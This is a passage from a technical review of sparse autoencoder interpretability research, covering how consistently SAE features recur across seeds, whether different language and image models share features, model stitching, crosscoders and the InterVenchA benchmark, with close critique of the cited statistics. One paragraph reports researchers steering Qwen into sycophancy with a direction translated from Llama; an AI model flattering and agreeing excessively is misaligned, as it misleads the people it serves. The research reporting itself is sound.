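| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder matches in another run, on average | 75% |
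| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 runs | About 50% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Peng and colleagues | Google embeddings, 512 | Decoder matches one-to-one in one other run | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Google embeddings, 32,768 | The same | 54% |

A researcher could correctly report very different recurrence rates for the same dictionary, depending on how many runs must agree. Suppose half of a dictionary's features recur in every run, 10% never recur, and the other 40% recur in 62.5% of runs. One other run will match 75% of the features on average. Two other runs will both match $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.625^2$, or about 66%. Only 50% will recur in nearly all of 95 runs.

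*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reported a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The score is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features recurred. An average of 0.80 could come from moderately good matches across all features or from a mixture of excellent and poor ones.

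Training choices matter at least as much. When Lim and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 64 to 128, the stable share fell from 64% to 56%. At 256, it was only 3%. Most latents in that dictionary were never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. Longer training helped. Among latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the gains eventually level off, with about 8% of GPT-2 features still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

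SAEs with the older ReLU design and a sparsity penalty find the same features more consistently than TopK SAEs, but they reconstruct activations less accurately. A ReLU SAE trained on GPT-2 with about 62 active latents had 81% stable features and explained 83% of the variance. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents had 52% stable features and explained 89% of the variance.

Larger dictionaries often agree less across training runs, as Paulo and Belrose found, but not always. Gerasimov and colleagues found that making the dictionary four times as large reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2. In a middle layer of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6% to 47%.

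Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M but found far fewer shared features. Under 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, and under 2% were shared across three seeds when the encoders had to agree too. Even the decoder figure is far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found, so the encoder requirement can't explain the gap. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, and differences in training length and other settings may account for much of the rest. A stability figure for a network should therefore be reported with the training recipe.

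Most of these figures may also overstate how well runs agree. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes dictionaries easier to match, but they did not test runs in which the order also varied.

### What recurrence can establish

Two runs can produce the same artefact because of something they share, such as the dictionary's size or the sparsity limit. The figures from Peng and colleagues show that this happens. With 512 latents, 92% of directions recurred under a new seed, but only 59% had a match in every larger dictionary. So at least 33% recurred under a new seed but had no match in at least one larger dictionary. With 4,096 latents, the minimum is 14%. Some of these may be real features that a larger dictionary missed, but others are probably mixtures that any dictionary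 of that size would favour.

Absorption could produce stable artefacts in the same way, since it lowers the training loss regardless of the seed. Repeated runs would then find the same wrong boundary for a latent such as "starts with S".

Researchers can also raise the percentage of stable features without finding many more of them. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, and the share of surviving latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting where they report how many latents survived, only 1,699 of 16,384 did, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Steering with the surviving latents worked in 13% of trials, up from 6%, although this counts only latents for which a language model could produce a valid description. Average description scores hardly changed.

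Recurrence provides information that description scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had high description scores, but the share that was stable across runs fell sharply. So in this model, reproducible features depended on the network's training, not just on the text and the autoencoder. This is good evidence that the stable features as a group are meaningful, but it doesn't rule out absorption or merging in a particular feature, because both can occur in a trained network.

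*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features. This advice is sensible while the atomic theory remains untested inside language models. It also doesn't rule out using unstable latents, which may still be useful for finding patterns in a dataset. Someone who claims that a latent is one of the network's own units should show that it recurs across both seeds and dictionary sizes, and then test whether the network uses it. As Lim and colleagues point out, two matched latents can respond to the same inputs without playing the same causal role, so researchers would have to intervene on both to check whether their roles match.

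## Do different networks contain similar features?

Looking for a feature in a separately trained network, perhaps one with a different design, is a harder test than retraining an autoencoder on the same network, where the activations are the same each time. *Zoom In* set out the universality hypothesis in 2020, which holds that different networks learn similar features and connect them in similar ways. A strong version predicts the same features and circuits in every network, while a weak version predicts only similar functions, which each network may carry out differently.

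### Why decoder vectors don't line up

Researchers usually match features between two dictionaries for the same network by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. This fails for two different networks because the vectors may have different numbers of entries (2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B), and even when the sizes agree, the axes mean different things.

Suppose one network represents tennis along (1, 0) and finals along (0, 1), and another represents tennis along (0.6, 0.8) and finals along (−0.8, 0.6). The second arrangement is a rotated copy of the first, and the network works equally well if the weights that use these directions have rotated too. But the two tennis vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, while the first network's finals vector and the second's tennis vector have a similarity of 0.8, so a researcher looking for the nearest neighbour of the first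 network's finals vector would pick the second's tennis vector.

Real networks trained from different seeds seem to differ mostly by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on one network fail badly on a copy trained from another seed. A single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, restored explained variance to 0.85–0.99 in the inner layers of Pythia-70m.

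Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing properties that don't depend on the axes, such as when features are active, how far apart they are, or which words they promote.

### Matching features by their activity

The simplest method is to run the same text through both networks and correlate the features' activity. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the strengths of two features on token $t$, their Pearson correlation is

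$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Bricken and colleagues used this measure to find the second Arabic-script latent, with its correlation of 0.91.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared features from two networks with different designs. Pythia-160M is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and uses a mechanism called attention to draw information directly from earlier tokens. Mamba-130M has no attention and carries information forward in a running summary. Both were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens.

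The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model and recorded activity on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they took its highest correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer, which they call the maximum pairwise correlation. They made three other comparisons for reference.

| What they compared | Average maximum correlation |
|---|---|
| Neurons in Pythia and Mamba | Near 0 |
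| SAE latents in Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| SAE latents in two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Latents of two SAEs, with different seeds, on one Pythia model | 0.81 |

More than 30% of the Pythia latents matched a Mamba latent with a correlation above 0.95. Matching latents also tended to be at the same relative depth. For example, a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one near layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

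Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 appears even without switching to Mamba. Retraining the SAE on the same network lowers the average to 0.81. Changing the network's seed lowers it by another 0.05, and changing its design by only 0.02 more. The last figure may be slightly too low, because having more candidates for each match can raise the maximum but not lower it. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so there were 589,824 candidates, compared with 294,912 in the second Pythia model.

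### Comparing the arrangement of features

Two networks could also arrange their features similarly, for example by placing "king" near "queen" and far from "carrot". *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in pairs of models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

The researchers first paired each latent in one dictionary with the most correlated latent in the other, using 22,500 tokens of web text for the Gemma models and 30,000 for Pythia. They then removed latents whose top five examples included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, and pairs whose top five examples had no token in common. They also removed latents that shared a partner and pairs with a correlation below 0.1. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

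Next, they put the decoder vectors of the remaining latents into two tables, with paired latents in the same row of each, and compared the tables using two measures that rotation doesn't affect.

*Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) first drops the directions in which each table varies least. It then takes a weighted sum of each table's columns, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across rows. It repeats this to find more pairs of sums, and the score is the average of the pairs' correlations. If one table is a rotated or stretched copy of the other, the score is close to 1.

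*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) uses only distances. Suppose the distances in one network are 0.6 for king–queen, 1.2 for king–carrot and 1.3 for queen–carrot, and in another they are 0.8, 1.3 and 1.4. The distances differ but their order is the same, so their rank correlation, which is the RSA score, is 1.

Finally, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random and recalculated the scores to obtain p-values. For comparisons between layers after the first, most p-values were between 0 and 0.01. The next table gives some of the scores, with the average for random pairings in brackets where the paper reports it.

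| Networks | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | About 50% | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11, and Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | Typically 20% | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.195 (0.0004) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.30 | – |

The middle layers of two models were usually the most alike. RSA scores were far lower than SVCCA scores in every comparison. SVCCA can stretch some directions and shrink others to make the two sets of features match, while RSA compares the distances between features without adjusting them. The features of the Gemma 2 models are therefore arranged similarly only if we allow considerable stretching.

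### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared models that split text in the same way, and some of the models they paired were closely related. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four models of about a billion parameters from separate families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. These models have different tokenizers, so the researchers divided each text at the points where all four tokenizers end a token, and compared the models' activity there.

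Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary jointly on all four models, and its latents had a median correlation of about 0.79 between models. Joint training encourages that agreement, so separately trained SAEs are the fairer test. The joint figure was 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs matched afterwards, which implies about 0.44 for the separate SAEs. Features in these unrelated models therefore typically match much less closely than features in Pythia and Mamba. The studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap with confidence. Ognev and colleagues used models with less in common, but they also looked at only one late layer in each, and Wang and colleagues found that correlations fall in later layers.

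Features match better between more closely related models. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.70 for the best pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.74 after filtering out latents for things like punctuation.

A different approach is to compare the words that features promote. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all of it over many steps. Like Arad and colleagues, they applied the model's output weights $W_{out}$ to each decoder vector $d$ to get a score for every token:

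$$v = \frac{W_{out}\,d}{\lVert W_{out}\,d \rVert}$$

One way to compare latents from two models is to list each latent's direct effect on the output tokens that both models have, about 42,000 in this case, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. This works for models of any size. But it ignores indirect effects, so it is a poor guide to latents that supply information to later layers, like the one for "primary".

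For each model, Zhou and colleagues chose the 50 latents that best distinguished texts by sentiment, topic or formality, then looked for each latent's best match among another model's 50. The best matches scored 0.23 on average between a small model called MDLM and the much larger Dream, and 0.15 between MDLM and LLaDA. For MDLM and SEDD, which are the same size, they compared the decoder vectors directly and got only 0.08. MDLM, Dream and LLaDA were trained with one type of objective and SEDD with another, so they concluded that the training objective shapes the features more than the architecture does.

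The comparison can't support that conclusion. The best of 50 random vectors in 768 dimensions has an average similarity of about

$$\frac{2.25}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.08$$

so the result for MDLM and SEDD is what pure chance would give. That is also what we should expect if the two networks had identical features on differently rotated axes. The other pairs scored higher on a different measure, and there the right baseline would be the best match among 50 random directions after the same projection. The paper reports only that the average over all possible pairs is close to zero, which doesn't allow for choosing the best. Projecting MDLM and SEDD into the vocabulary as well would make the comparison fair.

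### How selection raises the scores

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates correlations too, especially for rare features. Suppose a latent is active on only one of the 22,500 tokens in a sample, and 5,000 latents in the other dictionary are also active only once each, at random places. The chance that at least one of them is active on the same token is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{22{,}500}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.20$$

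and the correlation would then be a perfect 1. With a million tokens, as in the study of Pythia and Mamba, the chance falls to 0.5%. Such accidents are probably not the main source of Lan and colleagues' results, since their scores for Pythia were similar with 90,000 tokens. The neurons in the Mamba comparison also had many candidates to choose from, yet their best correlations stayed near zero. But neurons tend to be active much more often than SAE latents, so they don't show what chance would produce for rare latents.

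Filtering has a larger effect, because it changes what the score measures. An SVCCA score of 0.70 for two Gemma models describes how similarly latents are arranged in the roughly 20% of pairs that passed the filters, not the share of features the models have in common. One filter had already required the two latents in a pair to respond to a common token. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, removing latents that shared a partner raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. In a test with two SAEs on a single small network, removing latents for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94.

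Leaving out punctuation is sensible because a network may gather information at the end of a sentence about everything that came before. Lan and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" but responds to names, and another that is active on the one in "that cat ate!" but responds to food. Pairing them because they share a token would be a mistake. But if networks do gather context this way, the filter removes some of the features that depend most on context and keeps more of those tied to particular words. The filtered score may therefore be too high for the dictionary as a whole and uninformative about its more abstract features.

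The p-values don't correct for any of this, because the shuffled pairings use the same filtered latents. A low p-value means only that the real pairing fits better than a random one, which is a very weak standard. Among 32 matched features for countries in two Pythia models, the RSA score was only 0.10, with a p-value of 0.03. This is significant by the usual threshold, although the two sets of distances are barely correlated. The same features had an SVCCA score of 0.72, so the choice of measure matters much more here than the significance test.

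### Shared text and untrained networks

Two networks may also have similar features because they processed the same text. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same data, split into the same tokens, and both sets of SAEs were then run on the same sample. If a word is common in that text, both sets of SAEs are likely to have a latent for it, regardless of how the networks use the word.

Two SAEs can learn some of the same directions from different text. Peng and colleagues trained one SAE on datasets built from Wikipedia and another on datasets that were not, as part of an experiment in which 26–59% of directions matched. But both SAEs were trained on embeddings from the same model, so the experiment can't show whether two networks trained on different text would contain similar features.

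Comparing trained and untrained networks should help to separate the influence of text from that of learning. Lan and colleagues randomised the weights of Pythia-70m, except for the embeddings, and compared its SAE latents with those of the trained model. Both sets of SAEs reconstructed activations fairly well, with explained variance of 0.63–0.80 for the random network and 0.70–0.82 for the trained one. But SVCCA and RSA scores between the two networks were very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. The researchers concluded that their method detects structure the networks have learned, not just patterns in the text.

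This is useful evidence, because if the similarity between trained networks came only from the text and the token embeddings, the random network should have shared it. But the SAEs in this test were weak, having trained on only 100 million tokens, about 1% as many as the SAEs in the main Pythia comparison. Even between trained networks, comparisons of such SAEs typically kept only 2–4% of pairs. Two of these SAEs with different seeds on the same trained network had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376 for matching layers. The random network's figures should be compared with these, which leave a much smaller gap than the 20% and 0.70 of the main results.

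The test also compares a random network with a trained one, but comparing two random networks would be a more direct control. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers largely preserve the sparse mixture of elements in a text. If so, SAEs on two random networks might recover the same elements, and their latents would then have perfectly correlated activity. SVCCA would largely ignore the difference in the latents' directions, since one set would be a stretched and rotated version of the other. Two networks that had learned nothing could therefore look almost identical. Real layers are more complicated, so this might not happen, but without the comparison we don't know how much of the similarity between trained networks requires learning.

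### What the matched pairs look like

When Wang and colleagues read matched pairs of features, they found that pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple, such as latents for a single word, suffix, digit or punctuation mark. These are also the features most likely to appear in a random network. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Below 0.2, most latents had no pattern that the researchers could see. Ratings by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, followed the same trend.

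Two latents can therefore be active on the same tokens and still be only moderately correlated. Suppose both are active only on the same four tokens in a large sample, one with strengths 5, 1, 5 and 1 and the other with 1, 5, 1 and 5. Their correlation is only about 0.38. Two features for a broad theme could easily differ like this, with each responding most strongly to different examples. Ranking pairs by correlation therefore favours simple features over the ones that would be more interesting to find in two networks.

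Inspection can also correct a feature's label. Lan and colleagues grouped matched features by searching their top examples for words from a list. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 pairs matched the list for emotions. Their SVCCA score was 0.83, the highest of the six groups compared, while shuffled pairs scored 0.15. The score alone does not show that the two networks represent emotions in the same way, because the word search may have mislabeled some features.

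The words behind the score suggest that the two networks arrange a list of words similarly, but not necessarily that they arrange emotions similarly. "Free" was the most common word in the larger network, where it appeared for five features, and it tied with "pain" in the smaller network at four each. "Kind" was also on the list. "Free" and "kind" often have nothing to do with emotion, as in "free software" or "a kind of bread". Other features did respond to "love", "hate" and "sad", so the emotion label has some basis. Testing whether the features represent emotions would require checking whether the "kind" features respond to "a kind man" but not to "a kind of bread", and whether other features respond to passages that express sadness without naming it.

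The word counts describe each group as a whole, so they don't show whether the two features in a given pair respond to the same uses of a word. They also come from only five examples per feature. Lan and colleagues suggest a further control, which they had not yet run, comparing the group with equally well-correlated features that have no theme in common. If those features scored just as high, the shared theme would have contributed nothing to the group's score.

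Reading examples also can't show whether matched features do the same job. Ognev and colleagues took labelled latents from their joint dictionary and calculated their input and output scores, as defined by Arad and colleagues, in every model. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores, so a latent that strongly promotes its words in one model may do so only weakly in another. Whole mechanisms can also differ in detail. Pythia and Mamba can both continue a repeated sequence, predicting B when A appears again after an earlier "A B", but Wang and colleagues found that Mamba stores the information about A and B at the token after B, one token later than a transformer does.

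A match with another network is good evidence that a feature is not peculiar to one network, provided that the controls rule out selection and shared text, but it is not evidence that people understand the feature. Researchers calculate the correlation between two features without describing either one, so even a value of 1 does not show what the features respond to. Two networks could share a feature for a pattern that nobody has a name for. A clear feature can also lack a counterpart, as the latent for Supreme Court citations did in the second dictionary.

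## Can features from one network stand in for another's?

Two features can be similar without being interchangeable. Correlation and geometry scores compare features without moving them out of their own networks, while a compatibility test moves something, such as an activation, a dictionary or a single direction, from one network to another and measures how well it works there. The resulting number has no standard name, but "compatibility score" is a reasonable one.

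### Stitching two networks together

In model stitching, researchers run an input through the early layers of network A, convert the activation with a simple trained map, and feed the result into the later layers of network B. The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes stitching as a test of whether B can do its task using A's representations.

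Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of language models from the same family, feeding one model's activations into the other's later layers. GPT-2 small has a prediction loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77, where lower is better. Stitching small to medium gave a loss of 3.08, so the medium model's later layers could use the small model's information about as well as the small model's own later layers could. The larger Gemma 2 models were less compatible. Stitching the 2B model to the 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

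The same kind of map can move a whole dictionary. The researchers convert B's activation into A's space, apply A's SAE, and convert the reconstruction back. When they moved an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to 9B this way, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Some loss is inevitable because decoder vectors from a 2,304-dimensional space can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. A moved dictionary is still a useful starting point for training. For a pair of Pythia models, an SAE that started from one needed 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance.

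Results varied more for single directions. Chen and colleagues took directions that make the smaller Gemma model answer in a particular language and used them in the larger one. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between.

Successful stitching doesn't prove that two networks represent things in the same way. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) got high accuracy even when they stitched together layers far apart in small image networks. They suspected that the trained map was producing activations the later layers had never received but that happened to give the right answers. Chen and colleagues made this less likely by training their map to reproduce B's activations rather than to improve B's output. But even a perfect map transfers the activation as a whole, so it can't show that any one feature in A corresponds to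 one in B.

### One dictionary for several networks

A crosscoder learns a single set of latents for two or more networks. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations of networks A and B on the same input, it computes one code from both and rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

$$z = \sigma(E_A a + E_B b), \qquad \hat{a} = D_A z, \qquad \hat{b} = D_B z$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest latents. Each latent has one decoder vector per network, and researchers compare the vectors' lengths to decide whether the latent belongs mostly to one network or is shared. If the lengths are 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, A's share of the total is 0.9 and the latent belongs mostly to A. If A's share is near 0.5, the latent counts as shared.

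The number of latents that look shared depends partly on the training method. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the older penalty on latent activity can make shared features look specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe a bias towards shared latents, which arises because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss more than one that helps reconstruct only one model's. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average share of only 0.89. They therefore reserved some latents for each model. On artificial data, this version found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually made more false discoveries too.

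A latent can also have decoder vectors of similar length without playing a similar role in both networks. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many "shared" latents whose two decoder vectors were nearly at right angles, and some whose vectors pointed in opposite directions. The paper concludes that crosscoders overestimate sharing. That may be true, but identical features would also have unrelated decoder vectors if the two networks use different axes.

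Testing how the vectors affect behaviour avoids this problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between Llama and Qwen without using the crosscoder, and used it to transfer a latent's decoder vector from one model to the other. They steered each model with its own version of the vector, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. A high rating is good evidence that the vector works in both models, but a low rating is harder to interpret, since the second model may lack the feature or the map may have failed to transfer it.

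They also used the crosscoder to translate a direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) from Llama to Qwen, and the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic too. No single latent was close to this direction in Llama (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the translation combined several latents. Because the behaviour transferred through the dictionary as a whole, the result doesn't show that any single latent means the same thing in both models.

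A universal SAE is another kind of joint dictionary. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, trained so that the code from either network can rebuild the activations of both. Unlike a crosscoder, a universal SAE can compute a code from one network's activation alone.

### Translation and concept consistency

These methods pursue two different goals, which Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate. *Translation* succeeds if the code from one network rebuilds the other network's activation. *Concept consistency* requires the same latent to have the same activity in both networks. With $E$ for encoders and $D$ for decoders, the two losses, averaged over inputs, are

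$$L_{\text{translation}} = \lVert D_B(E_A(a)) - b \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \lVert E_A(a) - E_B(b) \rVert^2$$

Translation can be perfect while the latents disagree. Suppose A represents tennis along (0.6, 0.8) and B along (0.8, −0.6), and that each decoder has two latents for tennis with identical vectors. On a text with tennis at strength 2, the activations are $a = (1.2,\ 1.6)$ and $b = (1.6,\ -1.2)$. A's encoder uses the first latent and returns the code (2, 0), while B's uses the second and returns (0, 2). B's decoder turns A's code into

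$$2\,(0.8,\ -0.6) + 0\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (1.6,\ -1.2)$$

which is exactly $b$. Translation from B to A is perfect too, so the translation loss is 0. But the consistency loss is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, and anyone comparing the first latent in the two networks would find that it responds to tennis in A and to nothing in B.

Dhimoila and colleagues explain how training could get stuck in this arrangement. Each SAE may first learn the tennis feature at a different position, and each decoder then learns a copy at the other SAE's position. A universal SAE limits the number of active latents in each network separately, so training doesn't penalize storing the feature twice.

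In theory, consistency should imply translation. If both encoders return the same code and B's SAE rebuilds $b$ perfectly, then B's decoder must also rebuild $b$ from A's code. Real SAEs meet neither condition exactly.

Both goals have a weaker version for when researchers don't have matching inputs. This version requires only that the translated activations, or the codes, have the same overall distribution in both networks, not that they match on each input. Many different translations can meet this requirement. If tennis and finals are equally common and equally strong, a translation that swaps them will match the distribution perfectly but be wrong on every text that mentions only one.

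### What happened when researchers trained for each goal

Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark called InterVenchA to measure the two properties separately. It tests whether tools made with one network's latents work in the other. In one test, they train a sparse probe on A's latents to recognise classes of images. To measure consistency, they apply the probe's weights to the activity of the same latents in B. To measure translation, they use the weights to combine B's decoder vectors into one direction and read B's activation along it. Other tests switch off latents chosen in A and check whether this removes the intended information from B without removing other information. The translation score also includes how well A's code rebuilds B's activation and preserves B's performance.

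SAEs were trained with different combinations of losses on three image models (ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP) and two language models (Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). Every version also learned to reconstruct each network's own activations.

| Added training goal | Images: translation | Images: consistency | Language: translation | Language: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
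| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Both, distributions only | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Both, with 1 input in 100 paired | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Both, with 1 input in 1,000 paired | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Training for one goal did little for the other, so good translation between two networks does not show that their latents match one-to-one. The benchmark sets some scores to zero when a probe performs too poorly, so a zero does not always mean total failure. The 0.60 score for image models trained only for consistency is also doubtful. In an appendix, the same SAEs score zero on the equivalent tests *within* each network, and it is hard to see how a probe could fail in the network it came from and work in another.

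Matching distributions without any paired inputs failed, but pairing 1% of the inputs worked as well, or nearly as well, as pairing all of them. For the image models, 1% is about 12,000 photographs. With only 0.1% paired, the image scores fell while the language scores held up, perhaps because 0.1% was only 1,200 photographs but 50,000 tokens.

On the image models, an ordinary crosscoder scored 0.79 for consistency. But its code is the sum of both encoders' outputs, so the two networks share a code by construction. When each encoder had to produce a code alone, consistency fell to 0.00 and translation fell from 0.60 to 0.32. A "shared" crosscoder latent may therefore be one that neither network's encoder can reliably detect by itself. A universal SAE scored 0.73 for translation and 0.44 for consistency, as expected from a method trained only for translation.

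Dhimoila and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, using artificial activations for two networks that shared 8 features and had 24 private features each. SAEs trained only to reconstruct recovered all the private features but put just 2.5% of the shared ones at the same position in both dictionaries. Training for translation raised this to 97.5%. That is much better than the result on the real models, probably because these dictionaries had exactly enough latents for every feature, leaving none for duplicates like the two tennis latents. When the networks had no features in common, training for translation produced no latents that passed the test for being shared, so it doesn't always create false matches.

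### Do people see the match?

InterVenchA relies on probes, and a probe can transfer between latents that a person would consider unrelated, so Dhimoila and colleagues compared its results with human perception. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, completed 2,063 trials.

In each trial, participants saw the images that most strongly activated a latent in one image model. They then chose which of two other sets of images was more similar. One set came from the corresponding latent in another model and the other from a latent picked at random in that second model. There were three groups of latents, all of which supported an accurate probe in their own model (above 0.9):

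- *High-scoring:* the SAEs had trained for alignment, and the probe also worked in the other model (above 0.9).
- *Low-scoring:* the SAEs had trained for alignment, but the probe failed in the other model (below 0.2).
- *Control:* the SAEs had trained separately, so latents with the same number had no reason to correspond.

| Group | Correct choices | Odds ratio, high-scoring against this group (95% interval) |
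|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 66.5% | – |
| Low-scoring | 58.6% | 1.50 (1.24–1.81) |
| Control | 51.7% | 2.75 (2.27–3.34) |

The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 66.5% gives odds of about 2.0 and 58.6% gives about 1.4. The raw percentages imply odds ratios of 1.40 and 1.85. The published ratios are higher because they come from a statistical model that accounts for differences in accuracy across features and participants.

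The control group did about as well as guessing, as expected. The differences between the groups are much too large to be due to chance, so the probe-transfer score picks out pairs that look more alike to people. Few compatibility scores have passed such a direct test.

The agreement is modest, though. If participants either saw the match or guessed, 66.5% correct means they saw it in only about a third of the high-scoring pairs. They saw it in about a sixth of the low-scoring pairs, which were classed as failures based on their scores. The particular feature mattered more than the score. The odds of a correct choice were 4.8 times as high for a feature one standard deviation easier than average as for an average one, but only 1.50 times as high for a high-scoring pair as for a low-scoring one.

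The study also validates only part of the benchmark. The researchers chose latents by how well a single kind of probe transferred, and only from the two extremes, so the study doesn't show that people would agree with the average scores in the previous table or with small differences between methods. It doesn't cover language models either. Participants saw only the strongest examples, which can give a misleading picture of a unit, and a randomly chosen alternative is easier to reject than a closely related one. A task with similar alternatives, such as two latents for different breeds of dog, would show whether people can identify the exact counterpart or just the general subject. Even if two latents respond to similar images, that doesn't show whether either network uses them.

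### Comparing what features do

Researchers can compare how networks use features by ablating them and measuring the effects. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this with three models that write reports on chest X-rays. They switched off latents one at a time and measured the change in the number of errors of four kinds: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severity. A latent was a candidate for boosting if switching it off increased errors of some kind, and for suppression if switching it off decreased them.

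For each model and layer, they averaged the four changes over up to 100 latents of each type, then compared the averages between models. The cosine similarity was 0.91–0.95 for boosting latents but lower for suppressing latents, and only 0.25 for one pair of models. The researchers suggest that all three models learned the same useful patterns, such as going through the anatomy in order, but that each has its own stock phrases that lead to errors.

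Two models can have similar average effects without having any matching features. Suppose one model has two latents, one that prevents 0.4 false findings per report and another that prevents 0.4 missing findings. A second model has two latents that each prevent 0.2 false findings and 0.2 missing findings. The latents in each model prevent an average of 0.2 errors of each type, so the cosine similarity between the averages is 1, although no latent in one model has the same effect as any latent in the other.

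Boosting latents may also be highly similar because almost any damage produces the same kind of error, in which case they would look alike without sharing a mechanism. In one layer of one model, switching off 494 of the 500 candidate latents increased false findings. Comparing boosting latents with randomly chosen ones, as Hoang and colleagues did in their ablations, would test this explanation. The contrast with suppressing latents is also less clear-cut than claimed in the paper. On a second measure, which compares how many latents mainly affect each kind of error, the researchers say that the confidence intervals never overlap, but for one pair of models they are 0.45–0.71 and 0.56–0.94.

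This study measures how similar the effects are, but it doesn't test whether the features are interchangeable, because it never moved a feature from one model to another. The result is still a reason to try transferring the boosting latents first.

### Scores for whole models

Some compatibility scores involve no features at all. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, introduce COMPASS, which predicts whether two models will combine well before anyone tries it. It multiplies two numbers. The first, *ease*, is how far the models agree about which inputs are similar:

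$$\text{ease} = \text{average over inputs of } \frac{\text{number of shared nearest neighbours}}{10}$$

For each input, the researchers list the ten other inputs with the closest activations in each model and count how many appear on both lists. The second number, the *ceiling*, estimates how much compatibility is possible given the models' types of training.

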